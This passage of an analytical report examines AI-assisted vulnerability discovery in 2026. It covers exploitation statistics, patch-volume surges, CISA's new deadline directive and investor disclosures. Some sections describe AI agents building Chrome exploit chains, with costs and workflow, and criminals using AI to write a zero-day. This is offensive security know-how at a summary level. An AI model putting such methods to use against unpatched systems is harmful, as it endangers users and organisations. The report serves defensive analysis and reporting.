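The comparison could also hide a real difference because the AI-found flaws are newer than many of the others. The 1.4% comes from dividing all 495 exploited flaws by the number of CVE records published in the same six months, but VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before there was evidence of an attack. The AI-found flaws date from the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop, so attackers had at most a few months to use them.

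A fairer comparison would include only flaws of a similar age. Without the 148 old flaws, 347 remain, and Epoch AI's data contain about 34,900 records for the half-year. So at most 1.0% of the flaws published in those months were on VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws by the end of June, and probably fewer, because some of the 347 date from 2025. At 1.3%, the AI-found flaws may have attracted attackers somewhat more often than other new flaws.

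This is weak evidence, since 1.0% is well within the confidence interval. The sample also probably contains too many serious flaws, which are more useful to attackers, because people don't always credit AI for finding minor ones. The products with exploited AI-found flaws include Windows, Linux and ActiveMQ, the program in which Claude did most of the searching.

Project Glasswing's record is reassuring so far. By July, VulnCheck had matched 126 published CVE records to Anthropic's ledger, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws. However, most of the flaws in the ledger were still secret then, so attackers would have had to find them independently.

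According to EconoTimes, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, told Reuters that so few AI-found flaws lead to attacks partly because they can be unusual and hard to exploit. The flaw Anthropic reported to curl in September is an example. But programmers and security researchers have examined curl closely for decades, so its remaining flaws are likely to be obscure. In less well-tested software, an AI model may find a flaw that is easy to exploit.

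Google's comparison also fits poorly with Stenberg's view, since half of the AI-found flaws in it would let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Both can be right, because a flaw can have serious effects and still be hard to exploit. The larger problem with Stenberg's view is that how hard a flaw is to exploit depends on the tools available, as PHP's developers discovered. His description probably fits most of the flaws that AI finds today, but it doesn't justify leaving them unfixed for years.

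### How soon attacks begin

Rapid7 found that in the third quarter, attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after the flaws became public, and 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week.

The 71% covers only the 43 flaws on Rapid7's list, all of which attackers exploited. Software makers and security organisations published about 36,900 CVE records in the same three months, or roughly 860 for every flaw on the list. A security team that knew nothing else about a new flaw could expect attackers to leave it alone, but if they did exploit it, the team might have only a few days to act.

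Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without a password or a mistake by a user, so they could attack any exposed system directly.

Attacks look much slower in VulnCheck's figures because its catalog includes less serious flaws and many that had been public for years. The table shows when the first evidence of an attack appeared.

| Time after publication of the CVE record | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
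|---|---|---|
| Same day or earlier | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| All exploited flaws | 884 | 495 |

The median time fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The table suggests that this was mainly because fewer of the exploited flaws were more than a year old. The share of flaws with evidence of an attack within 31 days of publication hardly changed, at 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Several news reports nevertheless took the lower median to mean that attackers had become faster.

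Within the first month, though, attackers used fewer zero-days and more flaws that had just become public. In half of 2026, VulnCheck recorded almost as many flaws attacked 1 to 31 days after publication as in the whole of 2025, while attacks on or before the day of publication became slightly less frequent. Defenders may have contributed to the fall in zero-days by finding flaws that only attackers would otherwise have known about.

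Google's researchers saw a similar pattern through August. They attributed the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly developing ways to exploit high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". They raised the possibility that attackers were using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, read the announcement and any sample code, and work out how to attack unpatched systems. The timing is consistent with this, but better organisation or ordinary software could also have made attackers faster.

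A flaw that a well-meaning researcher finds with AI can still endanger customers who have not yet installed the fix. An AI agent from Hacktron found such a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its publication in February, and five more groups within seven days. Between them, the groups stole data, gave themselves greater access and installed programs that mine cryptocurrency on the victims' machines.

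Many organisations patch far too slowly to prevent attacks like these. Verizon's report put the median time to patch at 43 days, according to Simulint. An organisation that takes this long would be exposed for almost six weeks after the start of a typical attack in Rapid7's data.

Attacks that begin before a patch exists are less common but can be especially harmful. Ransomware gangs lock victims' files until they are paid. VulnCheck found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws these gangs used were discovered because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days. Installing every patch immediately would not have protected an organisation from the first of these attacks.

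### Attackers with AI tools

On 11 May Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The exploit let an attacker get around the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. The criminals planned to use it against many victims at once, but mistakes in setting it up probably spoiled the attack. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and they released a patch.

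Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit. The code was laid out as neatly as a textbook example and included a severity score that the model had made up. A more careful group would have removed these signs, so researchers will miss some AI-assisted attacks, and perhaps most.

The same problem affects Rapid7's finding that only 8% of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter described attackers using AI. In the documented cases, people still chose the targets and goals, while AI helped make tactical decisions and carry out the attacks. Christiaan Beek, who heads Rapid7's intelligence work, said that company boards often confuse the explosion in discovery with exploitation, "which hasn't materialized". His remark fairly describes what researchers have seen, but it is less reliable as an account of what attackers do in private.

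Tests show that AI models can do much of the work of turning a known flaw into an attack. The ExploitBench benchmark gives models known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages and scores how far they get towards a full attack. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of 41 flaws, with occasional hints from people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on two. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study flaws of this kind, called n-days. Access to Mythos Preview was restricted.

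An expert could already do something similar with a public model in April. VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* describes a test by Hacktron against the Discord chat program, which contained an outdated copy of Chrome's engine. The work took about a week, including roughly 20 hours of the researcher's own time, and cost around $2,283 in model charges. Google had already fixed the flaws in Chrome. Programs that include other developers' code often update it late, and even a small criminal group could afford to look for such programs at this price.

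AI also produces many exploits that don't work. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025 and attributed much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, including code that did nothing or misled people. A public exploit is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it used to be, and defenders may waste time testing ones that don't work.

### A Chrome exploit in six days

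XBOW's attack on Chrome gives the clearest figures on how AI has changed the cost of a sophisticated exploit. Chrome puts several layers of protection around the code on a web page, so a single flaw normally isn't enough to take over the computer. XBOW combined three previously unknown flaws into a full chain, an exploit that breaks through every layer. A Windows user only had to load a web page for the attack to work. About a billion people use Chrome on Windows, according to XBOW's press release, carried by 中央社's *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026).

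One researcher, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, built the chain between 2 and 7 August by directing AI agents running OpenAI's public GPT-5.6 Sol model. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) puts the model charges at roughly $40,000. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and developed parts of the exploit. People at XBOW chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to combine.

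Dolan-Gavitt estimated that before language models, the same job would have taken a team of four between six and nine months. That is roughly 500 to 760 working days of skilled labor, compared with six. The saving in money is proportionally smaller. If a researcher costs $1,000 a day, an invented but plausible figure, the old method would have cost between $500,000 and $760,000, and the new one about $46,000. Most of the new cost is computing, which anyone with money can buy, whereas few people have the skills to build such a chain by hand.

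The six days followed months of earlier work. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that XBOW set itself the challenge in January and that its first complete chain took two months. By August the team knew Chrome well and had learned how to divide the work among agents. A criminal group without that experience would need longer and might fail. But a group that had built one chain could probably build the next much faster, as XBOW did.

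The work also nearly failed because Google was searching for flaws itself. One version of the chain relied on a flaw that Google turned out to know about already, but XBOW had prepared backups for each part and swapped one in. Attackers face the same risk whenever a maker searches its own code, and a secret flaw is worth less to them if the maker is likely to find it soon. A well-prepared attacker could reduce that risk with backups, as XBOW did, though each one takes more time and computing.

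XBOW reported all three flaws to Google, which reproduced the attack and paid a $250,000 reward, the first for a full Chrome chain under rules Google introduced in April. Google released fixes for two of the flaws on 25 August and 3 September, 18 and 27 days after XBOW finished the chain, and fixed the third in the same series of updates. XBOW says nobody used the flaws against Chrome users.

The reward was about six times the model charges, so honest researchers have a good reason to find flaws and report them. Oege de Moor, chief executive of XBOW, which sells automated security testing, said that attackers were already moving at this speed. XBOW's Chrome project shows that a capable attacker could have done the same with a publicly available model, but it is not evidence for his claim.

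Like XBOW, Anthropic has built such attacks. In October it said that one of its unreleased models had built five working exploit chains in laboratory tests, against targets including Chrome, Safari, Windows and Linux, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). Software makers have patched the flaws that Anthropic reported.

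Attackers have continued to find flaws in Chrome on their own. On 6 November an anonymous person reported a flaw that attackers were already exploiting in the part of the browser that handles XML, a format for structured data. Google had released a patch by 10 November. *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that it was the eighth Chrome zero-day of the year that attackers were known to have exploited. Eight is a very small number compared with the 1,072 security bugs that Google fixed in just two versions of the browser, but attackers exploited all eight before a patch was available.

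## How did security teams decide what to install first?

When Microsoft released fixes for about 1,413 flaws on 13 October 2026, it knew of attacks on only one of them. Most published advice told security teams to begin with flaws already under attack, then protect systems reachable from the internet, and leave the rest for their normal schedule. There is much less evidence of what teams did. The best data on patching times come from 2025, when many organisations were already slow to fix even the flaws that attackers were using.

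The October total comes from Microsoft's own update guide, according to *Microsoft fixes 1,102 Windows vulnerabilities in record October 2026 update* (Huculak, 2026). September's total was 974. A year earlier, Microsoft was fixing about 100 flaws a month, according to *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026). Most of the increase came after May, when Microsoft fixed only 130 flaws, according to *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (CrowdStrike, 2026). Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable said in October that the year's total had passed 4,000. The previous annual record was 1,261, in 2020. November's release added nearly 1,100 and took the total above 5,100.

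Oracle, which sells databases and business software, had a similar jump. Its July release contained 1,449 patches for 334 products (Oracle, *July 2026 Critical Patch Update Released*, 2026), up from 309 patches a year earlier (BeyondMachines, *Oracle releases July 2025 Critical Patch Update addressing 309 vulnerabilities*, 2025). Oracle attributed the size partly to AI, which helped it identify flaws, and partly to covering more products. It also issues smaller updates between the quarterly ones, and announced 945 patches for August (Oracle, 2026).

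### Why the counts differ

Sources give slightly different totals for the same release. For October, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 1,411 flaws, and *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) cites Talos's count of 1,415.

Counts of the flaws in a Microsoft release usually differ because they include different things. Some leave out flaws in code from other organisations, such as the Chromium code in Microsoft's Edge browser. Some also leave out flaws in cloud services, which Microsoft fixes on its own servers, or flaws that it patched earlier in the month. The count also depends on when it is made, because Microsoft can add or correct entries after the release. Other differences come from mistakes. Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) points out that Adobe's October list for one product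 had 34 rows but only 33 flaws, because Adobe had entered one twice.

Krebs reported 1,093 flaws for November and Talos reported 1,095, but Nair (2026) reported 1,235 in *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability In November 2026*, probably because he included a group of flaws that the others left out. In *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, Otto (2026) described the release as the second in a row to exceed the total for any previous year. October's release did, but November's fell short of the 2020 total.

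Oracle released 1,449 patches in July for 1,434 distinct flaws. The numbers differ because one flaw can need a patch in several products. Tenable's *Oracle July 2026 Critical Patch Update Addresses 1235 CVEs* (2026) puts the number of flaws at 1,235. However, *Oracle Critical Patch Update, July 2026 Security Update Review* (Ojha, 2026) gives 1,235 as the number of patches for flaws in code that Oracle did not write, such as open-source components. One of these two sources may have the wrong figure.

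A difference of two or four flaws has no practical effect on a security team. The disagreement over the number of critical flaws matters more, because some teams install fixes for those first. Counts for October range from 70 in Muncaster's report to 85 in Talos's.

### One update with a thousand fixes

Windows accounted for 1,102 of October's flaws, or 78%. Windows updates are cumulative, so one package contains all the current security fixes for a given version of Windows. An office computer therefore needed only one Windows update in October, regardless of how many flaws it fixed. Office, which had 134 flaws, and server programs such as SharePoint, which had 36, need their own updates.

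Most of the work of installing an update is testing and rollout. A company typically tries the update with its most important programs, then installs it on a small group of computers and waits for users to report problems. It then has to schedule restarts, find the laptops that missed the update and help people whose software has stopped working. Most of these steps take about as long for a large update as for a small one, so a release ten times the usual size takes less than ten times the work.

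An update with more fixes probably does mean more work, because every change could break something. If each fix had a 1 in 2,000 chance (an invented figure) of disrupting a program that a company relies on, an update with 100 fixes would cause trouble about 5% of the time, and one with 1,100 fixes about 42% of the time. The November outages, which some press reports linked to hurried patching, suggest that the danger is real.

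A company normally can't leave out a fix that causes trouble and install the rest of a Windows update. It has to accept the disruption or delay all the fixes. So for Windows, ranking the flaws helps a team decide which computers to update first and how long to test the update, but not which of the 1,102 fixes to install.

Oracle's customers have a different problem, because the same faulty component may be in several Oracle products and they have to update each one. The work therefore depends more on how many of these products a company runs than on how many flaws there are. Of the 1,449 patches in July, about 86% were for code from outside Oracle, and 410 were for E-Business Suite, a set of programs that companies use for tasks such as accounting and purchasing. In its July advisory, Oracle (2026) warned that some attacks had reportedly succeeded because customers had not applied available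 patches.

A survey by the security company Socura found that 22% of chief information security officers in the UK had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Patch Tuesday. Muncaster presents this as an effect of the larger releases, but some of the officers may have done it before 2026. The figure suggests that teams are under strain, but it doesn't show how many hours they spend on patching.

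### Ranking the October flaws

Security teams rank flaws mainly by severity, predicted likelihood of attack, exposure to the internet and confirmed exploitation. These criteria produced different rankings in October, as this selection shows.

| Flaw | CVSS score | Microsoft's view of exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Message Queuing | 9.8 | Less likely |
| Windows Shell | 8.8 | Already happening |
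| .NET Framework | 8.8 | More likely |
| Active Directory Domain Services | 8.1 | More likely |
| Exchange Server | 8.1 | More likely |

The simplest method is to start with the highest CVSS score. In this selection, a team would patch Message Queuing first, an optional part of Windows that passes messages between programs. But the base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether a company uses the affected feature.

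*November's Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026) reports that the only flaw attackers were already using in November was in Outlook and had a severity score of 6.5, which counts as medium. A team that worked down the list by score would have reached it late. Severity scores are still useful when a team knows nothing else about a flaw, and for estimating how much damage a successful attack would do.

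The second method uses predictions from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association that also forecasts the number of CVE records, publishes EPSS and updates the estimates every day. They come from a statistical model based on patterns in past attacks, including the type of flaw, who made the software and whether exploit code is public.

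Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws that each have a 0.1% chance of being exploited and ten that each have a 20% chance. On average, attackers will exploit one of the 1,000 and two of the ten. By fixing the ten first, the company would prevent two-thirds of the expected exploitation while patching about 1% of the flaws. These probabilities are invented, and the method works only if the company's actual estimates are accurate.

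Security teams have reason to be cautious about relying on the model's estimates in 2026. The model has little information about a flaw on the day it becomes public. It is also based on past data, and AI may since have made some kinds of flaw easier to exploit. Because public exploit code raises its estimates, the many AI-written exploits that don't work could push up the estimates for harmless flaws.

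Microsoft makes its own predictions in its Exploitability Index, which uses categories such as "more likely" and "less likely" rather than probabilities. These categories would put the Exchange flaw ahead of the Message Queuing flaw, reversing their order by severity. Microsoft's *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (May 2026) advised customers to "triage by exposure and impact, not raw count". It suggested combining the index with reports of real attacks and information about public exploit code.

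How exposed a company is to a flaw depends on its own network. The security company Fortra recommended in June that teams first identify their internet-facing systems, then prioritize flaws in services that attackers can reach over a network. It warned against putting every flaw labelled "remote code execution" at the top of the list, because attackers can exploit some of them only if a user does something first.

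Dustin Childs of Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys information about flaws from researchers, used similar reasoning for Adobe's October patches. Adobe gave its fixes for ColdFusion, a program for running web applications, the second-highest priority. Childs considered them the most urgent of the month because ColdFusion servers usually face the internet and attackers could apparently use the flaws without logging in.

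Ranking by exposure alone would have underrated the Windows Shell flaw, though. Attackers could send a specially made file by email or instant message and wait for someone to open it, which put office computers at risk even if nobody could connect to them from outside. Many companies also lack a complete list of their own systems, which they need to rank by exposure.

Confirmed exploitation is the strongest evidence that a flaw is dangerous, and in October it applied to only one of 1,413 flaws, the one in Windows Shell. A sensible order would have been to update office computers quickly because of that flaw, and to update Exchange and other exposed servers before internal ones. The remaining updates could follow after normal testing.

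Even so, a team has to read about hundreds of other flaws to check whether any deserve an exception. In October, Microsoft introduced "risk cohorts" to make this easier. Each is a group of flaws that a team can assess together by answering one question, such as which of its systems open files from untrusted sources. In November, for example, 535 of the 1,093 flaws let an attacker who already had some access to a computer gain more. A team could assess those flaws together by identifying the computers that many people share.

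Microsoft described the cohorts as exploratory and said they don't replace the assessment of individual flaws. Childs welcomed them but pointed out that Microsoft used to do much the same thing with its security bulletins, which covered several flaws in one component.

### Is it enough to start with 26 flaws?

In October, Tyler Reguly, who directs security research at Fortra, said teams would do well to start by patching the Microsoft flaws that had appeared in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in 2026. Krebs reported that there were only 26 so far. That is about 0.6% of the flaws Microsoft had fixed by then.

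A team that has fallen behind does well to start with the 26 flaws that attackers are known to have used. That is few enough for the team to install every patch and check that it worked, and the reason for starting there is easy to explain to a manager.

But the catalog lists attacks that have already happened. On VulnCheck's list, 23% of the flaws showed signs of attack by the day of publication, so even a team that installs every patch immediately may be too late for flaws like these.

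Waiting for the catalog does more harm with the other 77%, because prompt patching would normally have protected the team. A team that waits until CISA lists one of these flaws is relying on attackers to choose other targets first.

CISA's catalog also leaves out most of the flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use against its decoys. It may cover Microsoft products better than this suggests, since many exploited flaws are in website software. But a company that uses only CISA's catalog for all its software will miss some flaws that attackers are using.

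Windows updates are cumulative, so a computer with the October update already has the fixes for nearly all the Windows flaws among the 26. For Windows, Reguly's advice therefore mostly means finding the computers that have missed recent updates. The advice is more useful for products with separate updates, such as Exchange and SharePoint, where a team may have to decide which servers to take out of service that week.

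Reguly probably didn't intend the 26 as a complete policy. He also said security leaders should ask whether their teams have "the clarity, capacity and support to act", and his company's ranking includes exposure as well as known attacks.

### CISA's three-day deadline

CISA itself no longer relies on the catalog alone. On 10 June it issued a directive that tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix each flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases the deadline on four questions:

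- Can people outside the agency reach the affected system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE record, and each agency has to answer the first for its own systems. Each question has two possible answers, so there are 16 combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) explains how the directive sorts them into five groups.

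| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| Three days, with a check for intruders | In the KEV catalog and gives total control |
| Three days | Not in the catalog, but on an exposed system, possible to automate and gives total control |
| 14 days | Most other flaws in the catalog |
| 60 days | On an internal system, possible to automate but gives only partial control |
| Next system upgrade | Meets none of the four conditions |

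Tenable reads the directive as saying that meeting two of the four conditions can be enough for the three-day deadline to apply. Some reports gave the impression that a flaw must meet all four, and the example in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* was a flaw that did.

The October flaw in Windows Shell shows how the rules work. An ordinary office computer isn't exposed to the internet, and an attacker probably can't automate the whole attack because someone has to open a file. Once the flaw is in the catalog, the deadline for fixing such a computer is three days if the attacker gains total control and 14 days otherwise.

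Under the directive, a flaw on a public web server can have a three-day deadline before anyone has exploited it, which addresses the main weakness of relying on the catalog. Agencies have to fix a flaw sooner if CISA later adds it to the catalog, and they may get more time if they take the affected system off the internet.

For the most dangerous flaws, agencies must also look for signs that an attacker has already got in, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder. The accompanying guidance divides the three days into steps, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In the first two hours after CISA lists a flaw, the agency should work out whether the rule applies and alert its response team. By the end of the first day it should have collected evidence and then installed the patch. The evidence comes first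 because shutting down a computer erases the contents of its memory, which may include traces of an attack. The agency spends the second day analysing the evidence and writes a report on the third.

The previous directive gave agencies 14 days for most flaws in the catalog and six months for older ones, and had no rule for postponing the least dangerous. CISA hopes agencies will now fix urgent flaws faster because they can postpone many others. At one large agency, CISA found that 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

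Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. The 1% figure doesn't show how often such emergencies occur, because it comes from a single agency and measures the share of vulnerabilities. Microsoft flaws alone entered the catalog about once every 11 days up to mid-October. Not all of them would have had a three-day deadline, but agencies also run software from many other makers.

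Agencies have until 7 December to meet the new deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), so there is no record yet of whether they can. A notice from FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires cloud companies that serve the government to adopt matching rules by the same date. The directive doesn't apply to other companies, but CISA (2026) recommended the approach to any organisation in its announcement. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck said that India and the UK had issued similar guidance.

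### The database that stopped analysing everything

Ranking depends on information about each flaw, and one of the main sources cut back its coverage in 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds details to new CVE records, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the database, calls this enrichment and used to attempt it for every record. On 15 April NIST (2026) announced that it would enrich only records that met certain criteria.

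According to *NIST Just Changed How It Tracks and Prioritizes CVEs* (Jha, 2026), NIST prioritizes analysis of flaws that are in the KEV catalog, in software the federal government uses, or in software the government has defined as critical. NIST's database still lists all other flaws, but marks them as "lowest priority". Users can request an analysis of these by email, and NIST will provide it as its resources allow.

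NIST blamed a 263% rise in new records between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but CVE.ICU counted 48,150 new ones that year. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," Harold Booth of NIST told a conference on the day of the announcement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

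NIST also had a backlog that had been growing since early 2024. It moved all unanalysed records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled" and may never analyse many of them. None of these records covered flaws in the KEV catalog, because NIST had always analysed those flaws first.

NIST had already decided not to analyse every vulnerability record before the largest increase in AI-assisted discovery. At its 2025 rate of about 3,500 records a month, it could have analysed only about a fifth of the 17,004 records that appeared in October.

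The decision still makes ranking harder. Many companies use scanning software that compares the programs on their computers with lists of affected products. If a record has no such list and the software has no other source, the scan may miss the flaw. People can also mistake a flaw for a minor one because it has no severity score, when NIST has not reviewed it. NIST conceded that its criteria might miss some flaws with a serious impact.

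Other organisations can fill part of the gap. Software makers often supply a severity score, and NIST no longer routinely adds a second one. CISA answers its three questions for every record. Large companies can also buy better data from security firms, so the change probably affects small organisations most, especially those using software that the US government doesn't use.

### How long patching takes

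Even a team that ranks flaws well has to install the patches in time. Verizon's 2026 report on more than 13,000 organisations found that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalog in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely rose from 32 days to 43, CyberScoop reported. CISA's new deadlines are far shorter than that for nearly all the flaws in its catalog.

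The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion records of vulnerabilities on Qualys customers' systems. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) of Qualys counts each flaw on each system as one instance, so a flaw on 1,000 laptops is 1,000 instances. The figures here cover only flaws in CISA's catalog.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
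| Still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 27% | 35% |
| Fixed before CISA listed the flaw | 16.6% | 12.1% |

Abbasi also gives a median time of nine days from detecting a flaw to fixing it, compared with Verizon's 43. The figures probably differ because Abbasi's appears to be the time to fix one system, while Verizon's is the time to fix the flaw everywhere in an organisation. A company could update most of its laptops within nine days and still need another month for a few old servers, which may be the ones attackers look for.

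Verizon suggested that the data might show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit that organisations can't exceed while people have to make decisions and approve changes. Abbasi argues that more staff and better tools won't close the gap and that companies need automatic patching, which Qualys sells.

The figures don't fit a fixed limit very well. Organisations fixed about 343 million instances within 28 days in 2025, up 59% from about 216 million in 2024. They fell behind because the number of instances grew by 78%. Instances are also a poor measure of work, since a single cumulative update can close dozens of them on one computer. Part of the growth could come from Qualys scanning more systems.

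Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that Verizon's data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery. AI therefore can't be the main reason for the slowdown. Comparable figures for autumn 2026 probably won't appear until Verizon's next report. They won't necessarily show longer delays, because most of the additional Windows fixes arrived in updates that companies had to install anyway.

Abbasi found that when a flaw seemed likely to attract attackers, the organisations that did better than average all patched it without waiting for CISA to list it. Qualys's customers fixed 63.7 million instances this way in 2025, 30% more than the year before, but the share they fixed early fell because the total number of instances grew faster.

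## What did companies tell investors about the strain?

In July 2026 Microsoft warned investors that attackers might use AI to exploit flaws before customers had patched them. In the autumn, companies that sell security tools told investors that customers were interested in faster repair, but most of these companies reported only modest sales growth. None of these statements, as published or reported, includes the number of unfixed flaws, the average repair time or the cost of the extra repairs.

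AI Weekly also cited company filings to support its headline. Its 19 October edition counted 666 companies that had used the phrase "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks largely on their own, in US securities filings in 2026, and it quoted four of them. A company might use the phrase to promote a product, describe an internal project or warn of a risk, so the count doesn't measure how fast anyone is patching. Two of the four quotations, from the staffing company ManpowerGroup and the drug developer Recursion, don't concern patching either. At most two could support the headline, and two companies would be very weak evidence for a claim about software in general.

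Searching filings for a phrase is also less reliable because companies know machines read them. Some were wording their filings so that AI models would be more likely to miss information executives didn't want to highlight, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026). A company that was late with its repairs would have little reason to make the delay easy to find.

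Most of what companies tell investors about security is a warning of possible harm, a report of costs or delays that have already occurred, or a claim about demand for their products. Only the reports of costs or delays are direct evidence of strain, and they are the hardest to find.

### What US rules require

Most companies whose shares trade on US markets file a Form 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) each year and a Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. They have to describe the main risks to their business, known as risk factors. TipRanks' *Microsoft (MSFT) Risk Analysis* counted 27 risk factors in one Microsoft report.

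Companies have a legal reason to list many risks. A 1995 US law gives them some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong if they warned investors of the important things that could go wrong. At the start of its July earnings call, for example, Microsoft said its results could differ from its predictions because of the risks listed in its filings. A company may therefore warn of slow patching because a serious delay is possible, even if its own patching is fast, so the warning is not evidence of a backlog.

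Companies can also understate a problem when they warn investors about it. In 2018 Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors its risk factors had not materially changed, although Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' private data. In 2021 a US appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Since then, companies have had good reason not to describe a serious problem as merely possible if it has already happened.

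In 2023, the SEC added rules that required companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The rules also required companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks and who oversees this work.

An incident under these rules involves unauthorised activity on the company's own systems. A flaw that a researcher finds in a product is not an incident, however serious. The rules did not require companies to disclose how many flaws were unfixed or how long fixes took, and they allowed companies to leave out technical details of weaknesses if publishing them would hinder the repair.

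Under the general rules on financial reporting, companies discuss repair costs that are large enough to matter to investors. For the biggest software makers, such a cost would have to be very large. Microsoft made about $128 billion in operating profit in its 2025 financial year. If it spent an extra $500 million a year on fixing flaws, a hypothetical sum that would pay for well over a thousand programmers, the expense would equal about 0.4% of that profit. Microsoft could probably leave such a cost out of its reports even if its security teams were overwhelmed.

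### Microsoft's warnings

In its July 2026 annual report, Microsoft described both queues in which flaws can build up. It wrote that it must improve how it develops and releases updates so it can deal with vulnerabilities "in a timely manner", in its own and others' products. It also warned that flaws can persist after it issues a patch, either because customers haven't installed it or because attackers "reconstruct and exploit the vulnerabilities before patching", possibly with the help of AI. This appears to describe n-day attacks.

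Some of this wording is older than the surge in discovery. A copy of the *Risk Factors* from Microsoft's 2025 report contains almost the same sentence about timely updates, so repeating it in 2026 does not show that Microsoft had fallen behind. The new parts mostly concern AI. Microsoft first mentioned AI-based and automated defences in 2026, and an earlier version of the warning about unpatched flaws did not refer to attackers using AI. By July, then, Microsoft considered AI-assisted attacks on unpatched systems a large enough risk to tell investors about, though it did not report how often they happened.

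Microsoft also listed several ways in which patching problems could cost it money:

- The cost of protecting products and customers could reduce its operating margins.
- Customers might spend more on protecting their existing systems and put off buying new products.
- Customers might hold Microsoft responsible for flaws, or switch to a competitor.
- Work to repair the damage from an attack could itself cause outages or lose data.

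The company also said that AI-written code could introduce new vulnerabilities. It said it can't always drop an old product when a safer one is available, because customers expect continued support. Each version it supports adds to the repair work.

All these warnings use words such as "could" and "may". In the same part of the report, Microsoft used the past tense to describe other security failures, including an attack by a foreign state that affected some of its customers. The difference suggests that Microsoft did not believe slow patching had already caused it serious financial harm. But the report came out three months before the record October update, and a backlog could grow for some time before it affected profits.

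The discussion of cyber risk does not report any backlog, repair time or cost. The PHP Foundation, which has no shareholders, was much more open about why its fix was late.

### What security companies reported

Sales at the companies that help organisations find and install patches grew more slowly than the number of flaws, though they might be expected to rise sharply if organisations were struggling with a flood of patches. From July to September, software makers and security organisations published 220% more CVE records than in the same months of 2025. The table shows each company's annual growth in the latest quarter for which it was reported.

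| Company | Main business | Quarter in 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortinet | Firewalls and network security | July to September | $2.08 billion | +20% |
| Qualys | Finding and patching flaws | July to September | $188 million | +11% |
| Tenable | Finding and ranking flaws | July to September | $276.4 million | +9.5% |
| Rapid7 | Finding flaws and detecting attacks | April to June | $210.9 million | −1.5% |

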